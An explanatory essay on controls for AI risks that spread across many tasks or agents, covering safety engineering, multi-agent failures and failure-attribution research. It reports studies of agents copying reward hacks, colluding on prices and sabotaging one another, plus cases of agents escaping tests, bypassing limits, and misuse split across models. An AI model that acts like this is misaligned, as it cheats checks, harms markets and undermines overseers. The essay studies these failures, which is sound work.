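# System-wide safety controls for AI risks that cannot be traced to specific tasks

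## What is a risk that belongs to no single task?

System-wide safety controls apply to everything an AI system does, whatever the task. Most safety measures are narrower. A company that deploys an AI system usually identifies the activities that could cause harm, such as moving money or answering questions about pathogens, and restricts those. This works when someone can tell which activities are dangerous, but nobody can trace some risks of advanced AI to particular activities, because the harm builds up over many ordinary actions, arises between AI systems that each behave acceptably, or could come from almost any use of a general-purpose model. System-wide controls are one way to address such risks, but they have a serious drawback, since they restrict harmless work along with dangerous work.

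The subject borrows its vocabulary from safety engineering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, define a hazard as any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A wet floor is a hazard. The risk is how likely somebody is to slip on it, taken together with how bad the fall would be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take their definition of a control from the international standards body ISO: a measure that maintains or changes a risk. A mop is a control, and so is a warning sign. The chance that somebody slips anyway is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the controls have done their work. (AI researchers also use "control" for the ability to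 steer or halt a system, which is a different thing.)

A task here is a bounded piece of work, such as fixing a bug or placing an order. An agent is an AI model that plans and acts through tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Many agents under one operator make up a fleet. These agents are often copies of one design, each with its own context, so a flaw in the design appears in all of them.

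### How engineers match controls to hazards

Safety engineering developed from about 1950 to meet the needs of space flight and new military technology. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) illustrates its method with a syringe pump, the hospital device that feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. In fault tree analysis, the analyst names a hazard, here a wrong dosage rate, and works backwards through the human or technical failures that could cause it, down to basic faults such as a sticking valve or a resistor that no longer conducts. In a companion method, the analyst starts with the known ways each component can fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole device.

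Once the designer has listed the causes, the controls are fairly obvious. The designer can add a second component in case the first one fails (redundancy), make the second one to a different design so that the two are less likely to fail in the same way (diversity), or build the critical part to a higher standard. The aim is to prevent any single failure from producing the hazard. The worse the outcome of a malfunction, the more rigorous the development and checking, until the risk is acceptable. Safety standards also rank the options. The order, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is safe design, then guards and protective devices, then instructions for use, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

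All of this depends on knowing where the device will work. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it handles frail people who may move unpredictably, so the designer limits the force it can exert on contact and takes particular care over the control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. The robot is the same in both places, so an engineer who examined only the robot could not choose between the two sets of controls.

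McDermid and colleagues call this kind of safety work "downstream" because it assesses a product in its context of use. Work on the most capable AI models is largely "upstream". Developers assess what the model itself can do and how it behaves under attack, then adjust its training or add filters, often before anyone has decided what the model will be used for.

### Why a general-purpose model breaks the chain

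The first step, naming hazards in context, requires a list of contexts, and no such list exists for a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers cannot anticipate and test every way someone might use the system.

Car makers face a milder version of this problem. One of their standards allows engineers to analyse a component apart from any particular vehicle, and McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, report that this is hard even for an electric motor. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive the rear wheels only. Covering all the arrangements proved more complex than analysing one actual design. This kind of analysis is much harder for a language model that will draft contracts, write software and book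 flights than for a motor with a handful of arrangements. It is also unclear where the system under analysis ends, because other companies train the model further, build it into their own products and join it to other vendors' tools. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list these dependencies.

A second difficulty is that a capability can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another. For example, developers watch for a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues observe that this ability could underlie many kinds of harm, but could also just waste computing power on pictures of cats, or help find biological markers of cancer. Likewise, the ability to find flaws in software helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in, so a developer who removes it takes it away from both groups.

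Developers have mostly responded with capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that a threshold uses capability as a stand-in for risk and often neglects context, such as who is likely to attack and how. It is then harder to justify the safeguards and to decide how extensive they should be, because they are no longer designed to prevent a specific accident, as the syringe pump's second valve is.

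More testing helps only up to a point. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training, and they conclude that tests before release cannot anticipate every later failure. Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret without context. Traditional engineering may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while some attacks on AI safeguards succeed in tens of per cent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues point out that how serious that is depends on what the model is being asked to do, which upstream assessment largely cannot take into account because it lacks that information.

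The older method can still work where the use is narrow. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that many kept their customer-facing agents to tightly limited jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents. A person can still list the hazards of a job like that. The method gradually fails as the range of tasks widens and the agents begin to affect one another.

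### Three situations that look alike

Diffuse risk is expected harm that nobody can assign to particular tasks, actions or agents with useful accuracy. Attribution is the work of assigning it. Aggregate risk is the total expected harm from everything the system does over a stated period. A company may have good reason to worry about the aggregate risk without knowing where it comes from. This can happen for at least three reasons, which people often confuse.

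Suppose a company runs a fleet of agents that order supplies and pay invoices, and the accounts show larger losses than they should. The losses may have an ordinary source that nobody has found yet, such as one agent misreading the bank details on one supplier's invoices. Reid and colleagues write that such a fault can stay hidden either because the record of what the agents did is incomplete or scattered, or because the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. They regard both as record-keeping problems, though in the second case somebody still has to search the record. The company should investigate. It may want to restrict the whole fleet in the meantime, but it should be able to lift the restriction once it has repaired the fault.

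Or there may be no faulty agent, only a very small chance of error in each payment. If the fleet makes 200,000 payments a day and one in ten million goes badly wrong, the company should expect about seven serious losses a year. Better records would not help much, because they would show a vast number of payments, each with the same negligible share of the risk. The company can reduce the risk by lowering the error rate across all payments, making fewer payments, or limiting how much it can lose on any one of them.

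The remaining possibility is that the risk exists only in a combination of tasks. For example, suppose the purchasing agent may pay a new supplier a small sum without approval, and a second agent, which maintains the list of approved suppliers, adds any firm the company has already paid. Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they allow a fraudster to become an approved supplier by sending one small invoice. The risk can't be divided between the agents, because removing either rule removes all of it. Making fewer payments would help little, because one is enough. The company has to examine the two agents together and change how they connect.

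Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They argue that responsibility for it can be assigned only to the participating agents as a set. An auditor who happened to compare the two rules in my fraud example could easily find the problem, but in a large fleet whose agents adapt to one another's output over weeks, there may be no such pair of rules to find.

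A company that mistakes one of these situations for another will respond badly. It may keep searching for a single cause when the risk is spread evenly over its payments, or permanently restrict its whole fleet because of one repairable fault. The right way to aggregate risks also depends on the situation. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods that range from a weighted sum of separate risks to models of how the risks depend on one another. A sum is adequate for many small independent sources but misses a risk that exists only in combination. They also find that AI developers' safety frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often don't state whether the total is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues note that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

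### What a control examines and how far it reaches

A bank offers everyday examples of the main kinds of control. It uses a per-action check when it approves or declines a card payment based on that payment alone. This kind of check covers one request or action at a time and keeps no running total. The bank uses a targeted control, which applies only to tasks or users it considers risky, when it asks for extra identification only from customers who send large sums abroad. It uses a system-wide control when it holds every outgoing transfer for an hour, regardless of sender or purpose.

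All of these have counterparts in AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a classifier, or automatic sorting program, as a per-action check. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Some developers use targeted controls, screening users' identities so that only trusted people can reach certain models. Anthropic took a system-wide measure in October 2026, when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

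The categories overlap a little, because a company can run a per-action check on every action its fleet takes. Such a check still evaluates each action separately, so in the supplier fraud it would pass the small invoice and then the new entry on the approved list. A targeted control works only if somebody already knows what to target. A one-hour hold on all payments doesn't require that knowledge, but it also delays legitimate invoices and lacks the fine adjustment to circumstances that made the syringe pump's controls proportionate.

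Few companies would rely on one control alone. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as the use of several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Their example is infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing can together cut the risk substantially, although none works perfectly. The safeguards need not all be part of the AI model. For example, a defence against biological weapons can include both a model's refusal to help make one and restrictions on the materials.

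How much protection the layers provide together depends heavily on whether they are independent. A flood can disable a pump and its backup together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. McDermid and colleagues expect something similar in AI, since two models with the same training data are likely to have similar limitations. Bengio and colleagues add that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. It may do less against what they call systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes behaviour and institutions.

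A developer or deployer facing diffuse risk therefore has three options. It can invest in better records and analysis until it can trace the risk well enough to target its controls. It can apply a few controls to the whole system and accept that they will also hinder harmless work. Or it can combine the two, using system-wide limits for risk it cannot trace and targeted controls where it can identify the danger.

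## How can every action pass its check and the whole still cause harm?

A per-action check can miss any harm that depends on how actions combine. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) define emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the system's components, because it arises through their interaction. In two imagined settings, an electricity grid and a welfare system, they identify patterns such as trading agents following one another into the same trades, tacit price-fixing, and "implicit social scoring" of benefit claimants. The taxonomy they consider closest to their own, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), sorts failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

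Such lists mostly describe what a failure looks like afterward. To choose controls, a company also needs to know how the harm comes about.

### Small amounts that add up

Suppose a shop's agents may refund any customer up to £50 without approval, and the shop can afford £100,000 of refunds a month. After 2,000 refunds of £50 in a month, the next one exceeds the limit, even though it is as small and reasonable as the first. In general, if a check lets each action use up to an amount *t*, and the system can bear a total of *L*, then more than *L*/*t* actions can exceed the total while every one of them passes. Halving the allowance to £25 only raises that number to 4,000, which busy agents may still reach.

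Every one of the refunds could be correct. Similarly, in one scenario from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), four researchers' agents had 92 jobs to run overnight, all of them legitimate. The jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but the shared budget was 100 million. At least one researcher's work had to wait, and inspecting any single job could not determine whose.

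### Sound agents that combine badly

In other cases the total is fine and the harm comes from the connection between agents, as in the supplier fraud. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a data leak. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent uses the data in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report, including private payroll information, to a customer.

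Paliskara and colleagues measured how much groups lose when each agent serves a different person. They compared a team, with one agent per user, to a single "coordinator" agent that served everybody. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget, programmers' agents shared a queue for merging code before a release, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, and personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. They tested up to five models in each setting and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

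The coordinator did better in every setting. With a shared computing budget, it achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. The gap was smaller at the merge queue, where the coordinator achieved 92% and teams 81%. In the personal assistant setting, coordinators honoured one user's particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, about twice as often as teams did.

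The model and the users' requests were the same in both arrangements, so the gap comes from the arrangement. The personal assistants show how this can happen without any agent being obviously at fault. In at least 94% of the completed team runs, another agent sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the ordering agent had the request in view when it ordered in only 47–67% of runs. In most of the other runs, one agent had forwarded the request, but another had ordered the food too early.

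The coordinator does better partly because it receives all the requests in one place, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the clinic scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. More communication didn't help, since Opus 5 teams did better at the clinic without direct messages than with them. Firmer instructions, including one to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering them an alternative, raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that the loss can be avoided even with many agents.

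Agents can also coordinate in ways that benefit themselves but harm everyone else. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A regulator who checked only one seller's price would see nothing unusual. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic alignment drift" for cases like this, where agents that seem well behaved individually settle into collusion that audits of single agents cannot detect.

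### Many agents that make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to react alike to the same situation. In an Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents that came online together to build a game chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code, which was only a nuisance. In another test, agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity decided to submit requests automatically, 30 times a second. One agent might have got its jobs through that way, but in one run the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

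*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect with an allocation problem. Nine agents could send jobs to two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two, so a group could finish eight at most. Suppose each agent picks the larger service seven times in ten. If the nine choose independently, they complete about 7.4 jobs on average. If they always choose the same service as each other, each agent still picks the larger one seven times in ten, but the group completes six jobs on those occasions and two otherwise, an average of 4.8.

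The experimenters produced something like this difference by giving agents random numbers, either one number for the whole group or a different number for each agent. In two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate under both conditions, but groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. No test of a single agent would have revealed this group effect. Trading agents that all sell in response to the same headline have the same problem.

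### Bad behaviour that spreads

Agents that start out behaving differently can become alike by copying. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The experiments used six commercial models, but about four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

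Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent passed the faulty test, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. An automatic check then labelled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, so it approved the cheating code and rejected the honest work.

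In teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cheating seems to have come mainly from a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid presents it as emerging spontaneously in teams, but in Vaid's own follow-up, lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

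In the later rounds, however, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

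It is less clear how much of this is social. Agents repeated an accepted cheat in all 84 cases when Vaid presented it as a teammate's, and in 72 of 84 when Vaid presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt. Most of the effect seems to come from seeing a cheat that worked. The team matters mainly because all its members see that cheat in their shared record.

This creates a problem even for a good check. Vaid replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code, and the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected code would stop the cheating from spreading.

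Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. None of the code carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they gave warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents with no such history. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

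### Nobody responsible for the whole

Teams can also do harm through what their members leave undone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work and eight coders each wrote one part. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

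The task was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both goals was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so a program that caught 95% of them had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to favour one goal, and the researchers wanted to see whether a team would make the same choice as an agent working alone.

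The team's program often caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times, so a few unlucky runs probably don't explain the results.

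To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than a single agent. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points. It fell to 4 points after adjusting for the three behaviours, which therefore account statistically for 84% of the gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. It can be reasonable for an individual coder to stay within its assignment, since an agent that rewrites others' work uninvited is also dangerous, but no one is assigned to check the whole program.

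The explanation holds less well on other tasks. On a second task, in which a news recommender had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model, Opus 4.7. In a third test, where teams wrote consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the other models. A company could not have predicted any of this from tests of single agents or from a team's record on a different task.

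Reviewing each coder's work, a kind of per-action check, did not reliably fix the problem, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the entire system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for overall safety was also unreliable. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

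### A harmful job in harmless pieces

The harm can also be deliberate. Someone can split a job that any one AI system would refuse into requests that each look innocent. A shopkeeper who sells someone a ladder has no reason to suspect a burglary, and neither does another shopkeeper who sells the same person gloves. Srinivasan and colleagues cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), who showed that an adversary can combine individually safe models to carry out misuse that neither model accomplishes reliably alone.

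This risk comes from the person with the plan, so someone with all the records could in principle trace it. But the requests may go to different companies, and then no single company has the records that connect them. Stricter checks on each request would mostly affect the many people who want a ladder for ordinary reasons.

### A feared harm that turned out small

A chatbot that slightly favoured one side in millions of ordinary conversations might shift an election without saying anything that a per-action check would stop. But a harm that would be invisible in any single action isn't necessarily large in total, and political persuasion by chatbots is a good case for testing whether it is.

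The possibility was worth taking seriously. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. In one of their studies, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to a children's charity.

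Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, then measured the covert version directly. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

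An estimate of the covert harm based on the effect of an open conversation would have been off by a factor of ten or twenty, depending on the measure. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. I would put more weight on the experiment than on this lack of evidence, because covert persuasion is designed to be hard to notice.

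A small effect per person can still matter. If one operator pushed ten million users in the same direction and shifted their support by 1 percentage point, 100,000 people would change sides. The experiment also covered only one policy over eight weeks. But a company can now weigh a measured effect against the drawbacks of a control. Without such a measurement, it might restrict every political conversation on its service to prevent a harm it had overestimated twentyfold.

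### From simulated teams to real ones

The experiments on agent teams are limited because the researchers created the temptations and conflicts themselves. Vaid's problems had a test that no honest solution could pass, Srinivasan and colleagues set conflicting goals, and Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents too little of a resource they all needed. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The resulting percentages apply once a temptation or conflict exists, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own fleet will meet one.

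The results also vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat from a teammate in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. No figure from these studies is a safe estimate for a fleet that runs on a different model.

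Real deployments should be safer than Anthropic's tests in some respects. Anthropic expects deployed agents to act with more variety, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be copies of Claude. This is less reassuring for a single company, whose agents are often copies of one design, but the company can appoint a lead agent or write better instructions, as the researchers did with some success. Paliskara and colleagues caution that these remedies may be unavailable when unrelated users' agents happen to meet, for example in a shared code repository.

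Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues cite the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as serious harm that a group of agents has already caused. In an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic ordered three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each order made sense by itself, but the agents soon took one another for saboteurs and began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's processes. Nearly all runs with the newer Mythos 5 model ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

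For a particular fleet, the most informative test is probably to give the same work to one agent and to a team and compare the results, as these researchers did. This takes a lot of compute. Running teams of Claude Opus 5 agents once through the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

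## Can such a risk be traced to its sources?

A company can find out whether a team of agents does more harm than a single agent by giving both the same work. To target its controls, it also needs to know which agents or actions the harm comes from. Some researchers calculate how much of a harm to attribute to each agent when they already know what each one did. Others search the record of a failed run for the step that went wrong.

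### Dividing a harm among agents

The obvious test of responsibility is whether the harm would have occurred without the action. If a driver runs a red light and hits another car, the driver caused the collision because it would not have happened had they stopped. This counterfactual test works well for a single cause but can fail when several causes combine.

Suppose several agents place orders on one company account, and the company cannot pay its suppliers if open orders exceed £100,000. If two agents each commit £60,000, the total is £120,000. Removing either one would reduce it to £60,000, so by the counterfactual test each agent is fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200%. If a third agent also commits £60,000, the total is £180,000, and removing any one agent would still leave £120,000. By the same test no agent is responsible, although the company still cannot pay.

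Redundancy of this kind is common in fleets. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team where every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same work, so every agent's measured contribution is zero.

The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. An agent's Shapley value is the harm it adds when the agents join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining. With two ordering agents, whichever joins second takes the total over the limit. Each is second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the blame. With three agents, the second to join still takes the total over the limit, and the third adds nothing because the harm has already occurred. Each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets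 one third.

In symbols, let v(S) be the harm when only the agents in a group S act. Here it is 1 if their orders exceed £100,000 and 0 otherwise. Among n agents, the share of agent i is

φ(i) = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out agent i, and s is the number of agents in S. The difference in brackets is the harm that agent i adds to the group. The fraction in front is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the agents in S come before agent i. With three ordering agents, the difference is 1 only when S contains exactly one other agent. Two groups meet this condition, and each has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so the sum is 1/3.

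Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, and agents that contribute equally get equal shares. These properties are useful for splitting a bill, but they don't determine which agent the company should restrict. With two agents, each has half of the blame, and stopping either one prevents all of the harm. With three, each has a third, but stopping only one prevents none of the harm, so the company would have to stop two or hold each to £33,000. The shares also don't account for the work lost when an agent is restricted. If one of the two agents orders parts that keep a factory running and the other orders office furniture, the company should stop the one ordering furniture, even though their shares are equal.

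*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. The researchers counted an event as extreme when a measure of risk passed a threshold, then divided that risk among all the preceding actions. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because even four agents acting over five rounds take 20 actions, which form about a million groups. The researchers therefore sampled the possibilities, and 1,000 samples usually came very close to the exact answer.

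Tang and colleagues suggest that their results can guide prevention, for example by restricting high-risk agents. This does not always work, as the example of the ordering agents shows. If an agent accounts for a large share of the risk, that is a reason to try restricting it. Researchers can test the restriction in a simulation by rerunning events with it in place, but a company cannot rerun past events with its real customers.

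Scale is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a relative of the Shapley value to divide activity among 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. On one technology topic, the 90% of users with the fewest followers accounted for 76.4% of the discussion's "heat", a score based on followers, posts and replies. In samples of 100 users from the most visible 5%, that group's share was only 52%. A company that audits only its most prominent agents could similarly underestimate the contribution of the rest. But a large share is, in the paper's words, "not a claim of counterfactual causation". The method divides a score, and the discussion might have gone much the same way without any particular user.

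### Searching a record for the faulty step

The Shapley formula requires the harm for every combination of agents, but the log of one failed run records the outcome for only one combination. Most research on AI agents therefore addresses the narrower question of whether an investigator can use the log to find the agent and step that caused the failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required web searches or work with files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures. In each one, they looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

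The researchers then gave the logs to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, and was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at finding the step when it read one step at a time, but was right only 14.2% of the time, little better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing.

Results have improved since then, partly because of better models and partly because of better search methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on part of the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o but gave it a procedure called EMFA in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA works back from the wrong answer through the steps that supplied the information.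 It marks where errors enter and whether a later step corrects them, and separately looks for agents stuck in a loop. For up to four suspect steps, the model then judges whether repairing that step would have made the run succeed.

Two newer benchmarks are closer to what a company would face. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, including everything each agent received before it acted. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. The paper also describes a method, RCTA, that summarises the log in segments, retrieves the suspicious steps, and checks whether each error was already present in the instructions the agent received.

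| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | GPT-4o, best prompt for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
| Who&When, short runs (about 9 steps) | GPT-4o with EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, short runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long runs (about 29 steps) | GPT-4o with EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
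| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | AI investigator that searches the complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% | Chen, Wang and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |

A company that restricted whichever agent the 2026 methods identified would restrict the wrong one in about 18 to 49 failures out of 100. Zheng and colleagues' scores on long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so one log changes a score by 3.6 points and small differences between models mean little. The TraceElephant figures apply when the investigator knows the correct answer to the task. Without it, they fall to 59.1% and 26.1%. On LongRCA Bench, always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, only 10.8 points below the 51.1% score. A stronger model, GPT-5.6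 Sol, identified the right agent in 64.5% of a sample of 200 of those failures and the right step in 30.0%.

Much higher scores exist, but they come from artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking program that found the right step in 90.9% of failures on a benchmark called Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. After training on TraceElephant, where the failures arose naturally, the program found the right step in 27.1% of failures.

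The inserted errors leave traces unrelated to the cause. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error in 310 of 311 runs, so a program could find the error by picking the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps. Such scores don't show how well a company could trace its own failures.

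Using models' internal activity may improve tracing. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Qwen model as it processed the short runs. The classifier found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples and the model did not, so it may have learned patterns in the labelling as well as signs of the error.

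### Failures with more than one source

Each failure in Who&When Pro has a single source because the researchers put it there. Natural failures may have several, but the benchmarks still give each one a single label. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) assumes that only one early decision introduces the fatal error. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) accepts that a run may contain several decisive errors, but takes the earliest as the root cause, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues did. Using a single label makes scoring simple, but it ignores failures with several sources, which make a risk hard to trace.

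The ordering agents show that the choice of rule can change which agent is blamed, even when the facts are agreed. Suppose two agents commit £60,000 each, one after the other. Correcting either order would have prevented the harm, so both are decisive errors, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule selects the first. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead label the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. That point is the second order, because the second agent could still have held back after the first. With three agents that would each have ordered regardless of the others, correcting one order still leaves £120,000 committed, so there is no decisive error.

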